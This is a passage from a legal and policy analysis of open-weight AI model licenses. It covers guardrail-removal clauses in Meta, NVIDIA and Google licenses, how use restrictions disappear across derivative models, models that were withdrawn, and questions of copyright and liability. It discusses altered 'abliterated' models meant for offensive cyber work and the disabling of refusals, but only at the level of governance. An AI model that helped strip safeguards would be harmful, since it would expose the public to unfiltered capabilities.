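Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires users to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids them to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Meta may terminate the license of anyone who breaks a term, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it.

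The word "intentionally" protects an insurer whose fine-tuning weakens the refusals by accident. But the policy also requires licensees to tell end users about the known dangers of an AI system. If the insurer tests its claims assistant, finds that it now answers dangerous requests, and deploys it without a warning, the insurer may be in breach. An insurer that never ran the test would know of no danger to disclose, so the requirement gives careless licensees a slight reason not to test.

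Neither document gives Meta a power that a defect in Llama 4 would trigger. If Meta discovered a serious jailbreak, it could publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it couldn't require them to.

#### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

In the first version of its Open Model License, released in June 2024, NVIDIA (2024) reserved the right to update the agreement at any time to comply with legal and regulatory requirements. Licensees would then have to accept the new terms or stop using the model and its derivatives. This version didn't mention guardrails.

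This power doesn't depend on misconduct, and it affects a licensee much as the M-license does. But NVIDIA could use it only if the law required a change, so a guardrail failure alone wouldn't be enough. The law might require a change if, for example, a regulator had set a minimum standard for guardrails in released models.

The guardrail clause appeared in the license version of January 6, 2025, which NVIDIA published with its Cosmos models. These models generate realistic video for developing robots and other machines that act in the physical world. They came with separate filters. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail* (2025) describes a list of blocked keywords, a program that looks for unsafe frames in the generated video, and another that blurs faces larger than 20 by 20 pixels. A user who runs the models on their own computer can disable filters like these, so NVIDIA added a contractual penalty.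 The license ended automatically if a licensee bypassed or disabled a safety guardrail contained in the model, reduced its efficacy, or changed its settings.

This was an unusually severe term. It applied even if the licensee acted unintentionally, and it ended the license without any decision or warning by NVIDIA. The GPL gives people who break its terms a period to correct the problem, but NVIDIA's license gave none. The license also defined the model to include its weights, so the clause may have covered refusals trained into the weights as well as separate filters. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken such refusals. If the clause covered them, an insurer that fine-tuned a model on claims letters could have lost its license and kept using the model for years without knowing.

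A company could also lose its rights under the clause for making a legitimate change. For example, a company building a robot that responds to people's expressions would have good reason to turn off face blurring. Under the January terms, it would have lost its rights immediately unless it had first negotiated a custom license. NVIDIA (2025) left the clause unchanged when it revised the agreement on April 28.

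On October 24, NVIDIA (2025) added an exception, so that the license ended only if the licensee disabled or weakened a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The robot company could replace the blurring with a filter that suited its work, such as one that blurs the faces of people who haven't agreed to appear. An insurer could protect itself against accidental erosion by putting a filter in front of its claims assistant. Neither would need the licensor's approval, unlike a licensee who asks for permission under a RAIL.

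The exception is an improvement, but it is hard to apply. A replacement has to be both similar to NVIDIA's guardrail and appropriate for a use that NVIDIA may not have considered, and the agreement doesn't settle who judges this. A security firm that needs a model to write exploits might give only its own staff access and log every request. Those controls might be appropriate for its use, but they aren't obviously similar to a guardrail that blocks all exploit writing.

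Every version of the guardrail clause applies only to what the licensee does. If someone else discovers a jailbreak, or the guardrail never worked, the clause gives NVIDIA no power over licensees who did not alter the model.

NVIDIA's Community Model License, a stricter license for some of its other models, forbids users from weakening guardrails in derivatives as well as in the originals (NVIDIA, 2025). Any breach ends the agreement without notice, and the user must destroy all copies. Most production use requires a paid subscription, so the license is closer to a commercial product's terms than to an open release's. The license also describes permission to use a downloaded model as "revocable" without giving grounds for revocation, though its termination section covers only breach and legal action against NVIDIA.

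#### What NVIDIA dropped

Less than two months after adding the exception, NVIDIA (2025) left the guardrail clause out of a new license for its Nemotron language models, dated December 15. The license is irrevocable and doesn't let NVIDIA update the terms. It also drops the requirement that users follow the company's terms on trustworthy AI. The NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released on April 2, has essentially the same provisions.

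Both licenses still end if the licensee claims in court that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright, so suing over how NVIDIA trained the model may end a person's rights to it. Stripping out the guardrails doesn't affect those rights under either license. NVIDIA kept the term that protects its own legal position and dropped the one that protects the public from altered copies, without giving a reason in the licenses.

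The table compares what the main licenses allow when a licensee removes a guardrail and when a guardrail fails through no fault of the licensee.

| License | Licensee removes a guardrail | Guardrail fails without the licensee's fault |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | No power | No power |
| BigScience RAIL | No power, unless a forbidden use follows | Licensee must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |
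| Gemma terms (before Gemma 4) | Google may restrict use or terminate if the licensee breaks the terms | Google may add forbidden uses |
| Llama 4 | Meta may terminate if the removal was intentional | No power |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | License ends unless a similar guardrail replaces it | NVIDIA may change the terms if the law requires it |
| NVIDIA licenses of December 2025 and April 2026 | No power | No power |
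| M-license (proposed) | Licensor may act against all licensees on any of the three grounds | Licensor may require an update, add use restrictions or revoke |

### The move toward permissive licenses

NVIDIA has since gone further. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open source projects, released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a license designed for AI models. NVIDIA announced that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families, including Cosmos and Nemotron. The license lets people deal in the model "without restriction" as long as they keep the license text and notices. Like NVIDIA's previous licenses, it ends if the licensee sues over patents or copyright, but OpenMDW makes an exception if the licensee was sued first. In *For Approval*, a request for the Open Source Initiative to recognize the license, Dolan (2026) explained that the drafters had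 extended this term to cover copyright as well as patents after hearing from corporate legal teams.

The Linux Foundation presented the license as an alternative to restrictive and fragmented terms, and an NVIDIA vice president praised it as a simpler and more consistent standard. Neither mentioned guardrails. NVIDIA probably gave up the guardrail clause for simplicity, not because it had concluded that guardrails no longer mattered.

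Google changed its licensing at about the same time. It released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, under Apache 2.0, which it had not used for any earlier Gemma model. Google wrote in *Gemma 4* (2026) that developers needed autonomy, control and clarity, and should be able to build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". As a result, Google has less power over its most capable released models than over older, weaker ones. It can still terminate the license of someone who misuses Gemma 3, but not of someone who does the same with Gemma 4.

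In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a user's own machine. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that it also has an Apache 2.0 license. The ban on removing safety measures therefore applies to Llama 4 but not to Muse Glimmer.

#### Older models keep older terms

These changes mostly apply to new releases. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company has not retroactively moved the Nano and Super versions of Nemotron 3 to OpenMDW. They remain under the Nemotron license, which has no guardrail clause either. NVIDIA still lists its Isaac GR00T robot models under the NVIDIA Open Model License and Apache 2.0, but plans to use OpenMDW for future ones.

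It can be hard to tell which terms apply to a particular copy of a model. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Nemotron 3 Super's license as ending if the user removes guardrails without replacing them. NVIDIA now lists the model under the more permissive Nemotron license. If both are accurate, NVIDIA loosened the terms after release. Licensees have no reason to object, because they only gain rights. Tightening the terms would be much harder, because the new license is irrevocable.

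#### How common use restrictions are

According to Google, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants by the release of Gemma 4. Google's earlier terms required anyone who distributed a variant to pass on the use restrictions, so a very large number of variants should carry them, though some makers may not have complied.

The figures for OpenMDW are much smaller. In August 2026 Dolan reported that NVIDIA had used version 1.1 for 19 models and that the developer Arcee AI had moved six of its models to it. He also knew of at least eight organizations, including IBM, that had released models under version 1.0. These figures can't be compared directly with Google's, because Dolan's cover models released by developers and Google's cover downloads and variants. Neither set gives the share of all released models that have use restrictions. Google's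 totals reflect licensing decisions it made before April 2026, and the recent decisions by Google, Meta and NVIDIA all favor fewer restrictions. If this trend continues, use restrictions will become less common among new models but will still apply to a great many old ones.

Some Chinese developers, such as Z.ai and MiniMax, now write their own, more restrictive licenses. But Z.ai's main new condition, a security review for very large companies, doesn't depend on whether the model's guardrails work.

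## Whether a restriction reaches the copies in use

A licensor that reserves the power to restrict or revoke a license still has to tell the people running the model. It can post a notice where it published the weights, but many people got their copy elsewhere. Even restrictions in the original license tend to stop appearing with the model after a few rounds of copying.

### The path of a notice

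Suppose a developer releases a model under an M-license, later learns that its guardrails fail on questions about drug doses, and forbids medical use until it fixes them. The developer posts a notice on the model's Hugging Face page. By then a graduate student has fine-tuned the model on medical textbooks and published the result. A hobbyist has compressed the student's version, a software company has built a triage tool on the compressed version, and a hospital has bought the tool. The developer most needs to reach the hospital, which may not know which model the tool contains.

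The M-license relies on each person to tell the next. Anyone who keeps a notice file with the model must immediately add the developer's notice to it. If the student has graduated and abandoned the project, the hobbyist will probably never hear of the change. Gagnon and colleagues recognize the problem of abandoned copies and accept that license files alone are unlikely to carry a change to every downstream license. Under their draft for M-Apache 2.0, licensees also have no duty to pass on a notice until they receive it.

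The draft clause also sets no deadline for compliance, although in one example the developer gives licensees 30 days. A hospital that hears of the restriction on day 50 therefore can't tell whether it is already late.

Downloaded weights give the developer no way to impose a new restriction, because a computer can run them without contacting the developer. Hugging Face and GitHub both use Git, a system for storing files and tracking their versions, which gives each user a complete copy that works independently of the original. Gagnon and colleagues point out that these copies have no "call home" function or "kill switch", and that Git has no effective way to push a new license to them.

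Some software fetches a model from its original page when someone installs or restarts it. If the developer deletes that page, the software may stop working, which would alert its operator to the change, but a company that saved its own copy would get no such warning.

Users may also miss restrictions when they download a model from its original page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85% stated a license, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but neither their descriptions nor their licenses mention it, so a person could read everything on the official page without learning that the policy exists.

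### Registration, platform notices and scanners

Gagnon and colleagues suggest three ways to improve the flow of information. One is for the license to require users to register for something like a newsletter, so that any change to the terms triggers an automatic email. Users could stay anonymous, and the system would be cheap to build. But some people would see compulsory registration as gatekeeping, contrary to the spirit of open source, and the licensor would have to maintain a list of email addresses in compliance with privacy law.

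Registration would work best for people who download the model directly and want to follow the rules. The hospital would not be on the list unless the software company had told it to register. Someone who wants an uncensored model has no reason to sign up, and could ignore the emails if they did.

Hosting platforms could send the notices instead. Many owners of derivative models list the parent model in a field on their Hugging Face page, so the platform could alert the owners of models descended from a restricted one. This would reach many people without asking them to register. However, the platform would have to build and run the system, which would reach only people with accounts there and would miss derivatives whose parent isn't listed.

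Companies could also use license scanners such as Black Duck and FOSSA, which check software components for license and security problems. Many large companies already do. If the scanner's maker tracks changes to M-licenses, the scanner could flag a revoked model as it flags a code library with a known security hole. But users have to pay for the scanner and run it regularly, which a small charity or a hobbyist is unlikely to do. The scanner also has to recognize the model. If the hobbyist's page doesn't say where the compressed version came from, a scanner that relies on such records may not flag the triage tool.

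Licensors would not have to do any of this. Gagnon and colleagues consider compliance the licensee's responsibility and would leave these systems to licensors who are particularly concerned about it. This keeps the M-license simple for small developers, but it makes people responsible for finding out when they may not know there is anything to find.

### How quickly restrictions disappear from view

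No common license has the M-license's powers, so nobody has measured how far an M-license notice would spread. The closest evidence comes from *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which traced what happened to use restrictions in a model's original license as people made derivatives of the model.

In October 2025, the researchers collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face, each containing the page and files for one model. They used tags, model descriptions and names to work out which models were made from others, and found 1,033,781 links between a model and its direct parent. To check these links, they compared their results for a sample of 417 repositories with an AI model's reading of the same pages. By that standard, about 94% of the links they found were correct, and they had found about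 94% of the links that existed.

A program then checked each license for restrictions on harmful or sensitive uses. It looked for prohibitions such as "must not" near terms such as "surveillance" or "malware". On 200 licenses that a person and an AI model had already classified, it caught 91% of the restrictive ones, and 96% of the licenses it flagged were restrictive. If a page named a standard license without including the text, the researchers used that license's standard text.

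They started from 1,916 models that carried use restrictions and had no parent model, and found 133,812 descendants within ten steps. A step is one fine-tuning, merge, compression or similar change.

The share of descendants that still showed a use restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. This is the restriction's half-life, and the curve fits the data closely:

share still showing a restriction after h steps = (1/2)^(h / 1.31)

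By the formula, about 59% of models would still show a restriction after one step, since (1/2)^0.76 is about 0.59. The share would fall to about 35% after two steps, 20% after three and 2% after seven. In the hospital example, the student's version would have a 59% chance of still showing a restriction and the hobbyist's compressed version a 35% chance, if both were typical.

The original developer's restriction may disappear even faster, because the researchers counted any descendant that showed a use restriction, even one from a different license with different terms.

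A notice issued after release would probably reach fewer of the copies in use than these restrictions did. The license came with the model when the student downloaded it, so the student only had to copy the license to the new page. A notice that arrives a year later requires the student to return to a finished project and change it. Email alerts might make up some of the difference.

Merged models can also have parents with conflicting licenses. When people merged restricted models with unrestricted ones, 6.6% of the merged models had a permissive license, compared with 4.5% when all the parents whose licenses the researchers could assess were restricted. The gap remained after the researchers matched similar cases, although differences in the models' ages might explain part of it. Both rates are low, and missing licenses are much more common in the later generations.

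### How often an outsider can tell what applies

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public pages whether a restriction applied to a model. They called a model undecidable if it had no recognizable license, descended from a model without one, or was a merge of parents whose conflicting terms couldn't be reconciled using the available evidence. They called the rest auditable.

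An auditable model may have lost its restriction. If someone republishes a RAIL-licensed model under the MIT license, the new page omits the restriction, but the model is still auditable because anyone can see that the two licenses conflict. A derivative that displays a copied RAIL isn't auditable if its parent has no stated license, because nobody can tell from the public record what the parent's maker allowed.

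Only 38% of models one step from the source were auditable. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth step and 9% at the seventh. These figures can't be subtracted from the retention figures, because the researchers counted each model once here but each line of descent separately when measuring retention.

Xu and colleagues define the limit of auditing, which they call the governance horizon, as the first step where the auditable share is 20% or less. This puts the limit at seven steps, but that figure overstates how well auditing works, since most first-generation derivatives are already undecidable. With a 40% cutoff, the limit would be one step.

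A restriction may still apply even if the model's page doesn't mention it. A RAIL requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its restrictions, and the student's failure to do so doesn't mean the original licensor has dropped them. Xu and colleagues stress that obligations don't end after some number of steps, even when the public evidence for them disappears. The hospital may therefore be using the model outside its license with no practical way of knowing. But a restriction that everyone can see may still be unenforceable.

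The study covers only models published on Hugging Face at one point in time. It doesn't include the triage tool or the hospital, because neither the software company nor the hospital published a model there. People who publish models probably know more about licenses than people who buy software that contains a model, so the hospital may be less likely to learn about a restriction than the study's figures suggest.

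### Why software packages keep a better record

To find out whether all open ecosystems lose track of license terms in this way, Xu and colleagues looked at the Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers download reusable code packages. They started with packages under strict licenses such as the GPL and traced the packages that depended on them. They scored each license from 0, for permissive licenses like MIT, to 1, for the strictest.

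The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two. It then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three steps, while the share of AI models showing a restriction kept falling toward zero. An apparent rise at the sixth step is based on only 80 packages.

The researchers attribute the difference to how people build on earlier work. A software package lists the other packages it needs in a machine-readable form, and each of those normally remains a separate package with its own license. A scanner can therefore trace the licenses even if the programmer never thought about them. Fine-tuning produces new weights, and nothing in the process records which model they came from or what license it had, so the person who publishes the new model has to add that information.

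This explanation is convincing, but the comparison is only rough evidence for it. The PyPI figures measure how strict the licenses are, not whether anyone can see them, and packages rarely lack a license. The drop after one step was also about as steep for packages as for models, and software seems to do better mainly in later generations.

### Rules a platform could impose

Hugging Face could require better records from the people who upload models. Xu and colleagues simulated three possible rules for models with no recognizable license:

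- The model takes on the strictest license among its ancestors.
- The model takes on its ancestors' terms only if they all agree.
- The model must have a declared license. It inherits one if possible, and otherwise the platform treats it as restricted.

The researchers varied how many of the unlicensed models the platform covered. The table shows only the first and third rules because the first two produced almost identical results. The figures are the average number of steps before the auditable share drops to 20%.

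| Unlicensed models covered | Inherit the strictest license | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance has almost no effect until the platform covers most of the unlicensed models, because many of them have no ancestor with a recognizable license. A single missing license also makes the licensing of the models below it ambiguous. Mandatory declaration helps sooner because it gives every model it reaches a license. Even so, the results at 75% coverage vary widely between simulation runs, from 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which missing licenses the platform fills in.

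The third rule succeeds partly by definition, because a model with unknown terms counts as decidable once the platform labels it "restricted", even though the label may be wrong. If a researcher meant to let everyone use a small translation model but forgot to choose a license, the platform would mark it as restricted. Users also couldn't tell from the label which uses are forbidden. A better version might hold back new uploads until the uploader chooses a license, and keep "restricted" as the default for old models whose owners don't respond.

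Xu and colleagues think that long chains of derivative models will need records that stay attached to the model. Their suggestions include cryptographically signed records of a model's origin, license information embedded in the weights, and a platform-run registry of derivatives. They describe these methods as technically immature. A signed record would help an honest software company check what it was buying, but it would do less about an anonymous uploader, who could publish the weights without it.

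### What happened when models were withdrawn

Developers and platforms have sometimes removed a model rather than only posting a notice. In each of the following cases, they took down one page, but other copies stayed online.

#### WizardLM 2

Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2 within hours of releasing it without toxicity testing. Android Authority quoted an apology in which the research team said it hadn't released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process. The team said it was completing the missed test quickly.

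At first, the model's Hugging Face page showed only that the weights were gone. Under WizardLM's release post, users asked whether the weights would come back, and one accused Hugging Face of censorship, although Microsoft had removed them. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face.

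OctoAI, a company, had also begun offering the model as a hosted service. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* acknowledged the withdrawal and the reason for it, but still invited readers to try the model. OctoAI ran its own toxicity tests, which is more than many hosts would have done, though it had a commercial interest in the outcome. This downstream user learned of the withdrawal almost immediately and kept using the model, as the Apache license allowed.

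One of the copies, uploaded to Hugging Face by the user alpindale, still had 9,808 monthly downloads when the page was archived in July 2026. That is far fewer than the millions for gpt-oss-120b, but a two-year-old model would have lost most of its users by then anyway.

#### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available much longer after people learned of a serious problem. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* identified hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train models such as Stable Diffusion. David Thiel, who wrote the report, urged legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of the model, particularly those without safeguards against producing such images, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained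 on explicit photos*.

Eight months later, the model was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported over six million downloads there in a single month. Hugging Face said it encouraged people to use a version that detects and suppresses inappropriate images. Later versions of Stable Diffusion were also trained on filtered data. Safer alternatives and a well-publicized warning had not been enough to make people switch, though some of the downloads may have come from software that fetched the model automatically.

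Runway, which had published the model, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. The article's writers had recently questioned both companies and believed that this had prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them that it hadn't taken the model down. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing makes outside pressure a likely factor, but Runway didn't confirm it.

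Runway's explanation was also a poor safety notice. A business that read it would have learned that its image generator was old, but not that researchers had linked the model to child abuse images.

The model remained on Civitai, another hosting platform, along with hundreds of derivatives. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies have since reappeared on Hugging Face. The user ZXC172 describes one as an archival re-upload, and flishh describes another as a mirror with no connection to Runway. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that the model still circulated widely.

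#### An altered version of GLM-5.3

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that an uploader called Audnai had altered to suppress its refusals. Its name included "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber", which strongly suggested a breach of Hugging Face's ban on models designed for hacking. But the company didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed this model and left others.

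Audnai's other models included a second altered GLM-5.3, with almost the same name but without the words "for-offensive-cyber". It was still available in November, as was another uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". It is therefore hard to see a consistent rule.

If Hugging Face decides which models to remove mainly by their names and descriptions, uploaders can avoid removal by describing their models more carefully. Testing what each model does would be fairer but would take far more work on a platform with over two million repositories. Removing one altered copy also leaves the original weights available, so someone else can make another.

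Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the platform had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. A Hugging Face co-founder justified one removal partly by saying that making models for political purposes violated the terms of separate software underlying the model. Here the platform enforced someone else's use restriction against a downstream user, which is what a licensor would need it to do after changing an M-license.

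NVIDIA has moved to buy Hugging Face, so a licensor may soon be able to enforce its own terms on the site. NVIDIA could alert the owners of every derivative that names an NVIDIA model as its parent, or remove derivatives that break its terms. But it has dropped the term against disabling guardrails for its newer models, so disabling theirs would not be a breach it could act on.

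## Legal force and liability

Suppose the hospital learns that the developer has forbidden medical use but keeps using its triage tool. The developer could sue, but it might struggle to show that it has any ownership rights in the weights or that the hospital agreed to its terms. The developer may still want the power to restrict or revoke use of the model, because it fears lawsuits over the model's defects.

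Developers have had good opportunities to test their licenses in court. People used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its license forbids. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had sued over such a breach. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

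*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) suggests that this uncertainty is one reason developers keep changing their minds about use restrictions. Stable Diffusion went from a license with use restrictions to an open source license and back. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT license.

### Copyright in the weights

A software license usually gets its force from copyright. Anyone who copies protected software without permission infringes the owner's rights, whether or not they signed anything. If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, people don't need the developer's permission to copy them, so threatening to withdraw that permission has little effect.

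Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office has refused to register images that people made just by prompting an AI model. It compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. A developer's role in training is similar, since the developer chooses the data and methods but an automated process sets the weights. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

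The best argument for copyright in model weights is an analogy with ordinary software. Courts protect a program's compiled code even though people can't read it, and downloading a model copies its weights just as literally. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled code is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. This seems right even for guardrails. People write some of the example refusals used in training, but copyright in those examples wouldn't normally extend to the resulting weights.

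Developers' other arguments are weaker. A developer could claim copyright in its selection of training data, but gathering whatever is available online involves little creative choice. It probably owns the software it supplies for running the model, but users can run the weights with other software. It could also argue that the weights contain copies of works it owns, but authors and musicians are making a similar argument against AI companies, so few developers will want to endorse it.

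Even if copyright protected model weights, it wouldn't necessarily support every restriction in a license. US courts distinguish conditions on the copyright permission from other promises in the license, and only breach of a condition counts as infringement. A ban on using a model for medical advice has little to do with copying, so a court might treat it as an ordinary promise.

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues found that there was still no settled precedent on copyright in model weights. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, they found that 61.4% had permissive licenses, so most popular models have few license restrictions to enforce anyway.

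### What a contract adds

A contract depends on agreement rather than copyright. To download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages, a person has to click to accept the terms, and US courts usually enforce terms that users had reasonable notice of. But federal copyright law can preempt, or override, a contract claim that is effectively a copyright claim.

US courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, because it binds only people who agree to it. Many courts follow that decision. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York took a broader view of preemption in a case that the lyrics site Genius brought against Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted Genius's attempt to control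 copying through its terms of service.

A California judge went further in May 2024. The social network X had sued Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts, for breaking its terms. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains that the judge looked beyond the specific preemption clause in the Copyright Act and found that X's claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, because X was trying to exclude people from material it didn't own. Meeker's *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024) notes that the opinion matters beyond data collection. The legal scholar Guy Rub welcomed the decision in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, but acknowledged that very few courts had reasoned this way about contracts.

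In a more recent case, Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting Reddit users' posts to train Claude. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a federal court held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims, including breach of contract, and returned the case to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) attributes the findings largely to Reddit's user agreements and technical safeguards. In August, Anthropic asked a San Francisco judge to find the claims preempted, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). The case helps licensors that make users click to accept their terms, but it concerns a website's data, not a model license.

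Henderson and Lemley expect restrictions on harmful use to survive preemption more often than bans on building competing models. A term against impersonating people, for example, protects privacy and doesn't mainly control copying. On this reasoning, revocation may be the easiest of an M-license's three powers to challenge, though it is the most drastic. It stops people from copying and running the model at all, which is much closer to what a copyright owner can do. A new ban on medical use would be more secure because it has a purpose separate from copyright.

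A developer that won would also have to show what it had lost, and damages from a forbidden use may be hard to prove because the developer gave the model away. It could ask for a court order to stop the use, which is what it would want from the hospital anyway.

Some developers may prefer not to win such a case. Many train on material collected from websites whose terms forbid it, and a ruling that strengthened terms of use could help those websites sue them. Anthropic faces this conflict in the Reddit case, because if its preemption argument succeeds, contracts will also become a weaker way to enforce model licenses.

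### Copies from third parties

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. In the hospital example, the graduate student accepted the developer's terms, but the hobbyist, the software company and the hospital got their copies from someone else. Copyright would bind all of them. Without it, the developer has no obvious claim against the hospital, even if the hospital has read the notice.

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) rely on each person who shares a model to pass the restrictions on. This creates a chain of separate agreements that one omission can break. For example, if a student gave a hospital a tool built on the model and left the restrictions out, the developer could sue the student, but the student probably couldn't pay much and the hospital would still have the tool.

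Courts have sometimes enforced terms attached to a physical object or a piece of software against its later owners. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help with AI models, because the developer may have no property right in the weights for the terms to attach to. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes how a group drawing up criteria for such systems responded to weak downstream enforcement by putting the duty to do no harm in separate criteria instead of relying on the license.

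Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks don't clearly prohibit removing a model's guardrails either. The Copyright Office says that bypassing guardrails, or fine-tuning in ways that avoid them, doesn't violate the federal ban on circumventing copy protection. The main US hacking law covers people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them. Someone who has downloaded the weights already has access to the whole model, so removing its refusals is hard to describe as breaking in.

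Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid. Laws apply to everyone who uses a model, however they got their copy. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit didn't depend on the terms of a model license. But laws against misuse don't help when a hospital uses a model legitimately and the model's guardrail is defective.

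A restriction of doubtful legal force can still affect a hospital that uses the model. The hospital's lawyers would probably rather switch models than defend a test case, particularly if the notice describes a danger to patients. A person selling uncensored models has much less reason to care about it.

### Whether disclaimers protect the developer

Open source licenses almost always state that the developer isn't liable for harm from the software. Gagnon and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't rely on these disclaimers. Many common law jurisdictions, including some US states, won't enforce a disclaimer that covers gross negligence or fraud. Quebec doesn't let anyone disclaim liability for bodily injury.

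A disclaimer also covers only claims by licensees. A patient whom the triage tool sends home with a heart attack never accepted the model's license, and the hospital may not have accepted it. If the hospital isn't bound by the license's use restrictions because it never agreed to them, it may not be bound by the disclaimer either.

A disclaimer also doesn't protect a developer from people who own works in its training data. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reported that a Munich court had held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics its chatbot reproduced, and that British and German courts disagree about whether weights can contain copies of such works. In a July 2026 case against the music company Suno, the Munich court held that works memorized in models on German servers infringe copyright, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI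 copyright win in Germany*. A released model may be on German servers without its developer's knowledge. However, the OpenAI ruling relied partly on the fact that OpenAI ran the model itself, which a developer doesn't do when other people run its released model.

Gagnon and colleagues think that a power to update, restrict or revoke would help developers limit this exposure. If a court found that a model infringed copyright, for example, the developer's ability to withdraw the license could affect the damages. This is plausible for a developer that acts quickly. But a developer that knows about a dangerous defect and doesn't use its power to tell everyone to stop may look more careless than one that never had the power.

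### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is a stricter test of the argument. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract, so Gagnon and colleagues are right about disclaimers under this directive.

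The directive makes an exception for free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially. A university that posts a model for other researchers should therefore be exempt. The exemption doesn't apply if users pay for the software, or if they provide personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service is a harder case, because it charges nothing for the download but releases the model as part of its business.

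If the model is exempt, the company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for its defects. An injured patient could claim against the maker of the triage tool, but not against the university. If the university had supplied the model commercially, the patient could claim against both.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data they never use for work. A company can't claim for files it loses to ransomware written with an altered model. Liability is therefore a stronger reason to act on a faulty medical guardrail than on one that fails to stop attacks on companies.

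#### When someone changes the model

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it to others takes on a maker's liability. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial change, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one.

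Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk. But a careful developer will have foreseen this change, as OpenAI did when it made its own altered version of gpt-oss before release. A literal reading of the definition could therefore make it harder for such a developer to argue that the person who altered the model is now responsible. A court might avoid this result because it would penalize developers for testing properly.

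The wording of the license could also affect the developer's liability, because the directive treats a modification as within the maker's control if the maker authorized or consented to it. The MIT license permits any modification, so an injured person could argue that the developer consented to the removal of the model's guardrails. Meta's ban on intentional removal would help it argue the opposite, which is a reason to keep such a term even if Meta could never enforce it against users. No court has yet applied the directive to a released model.

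#### When the maker can still update the model

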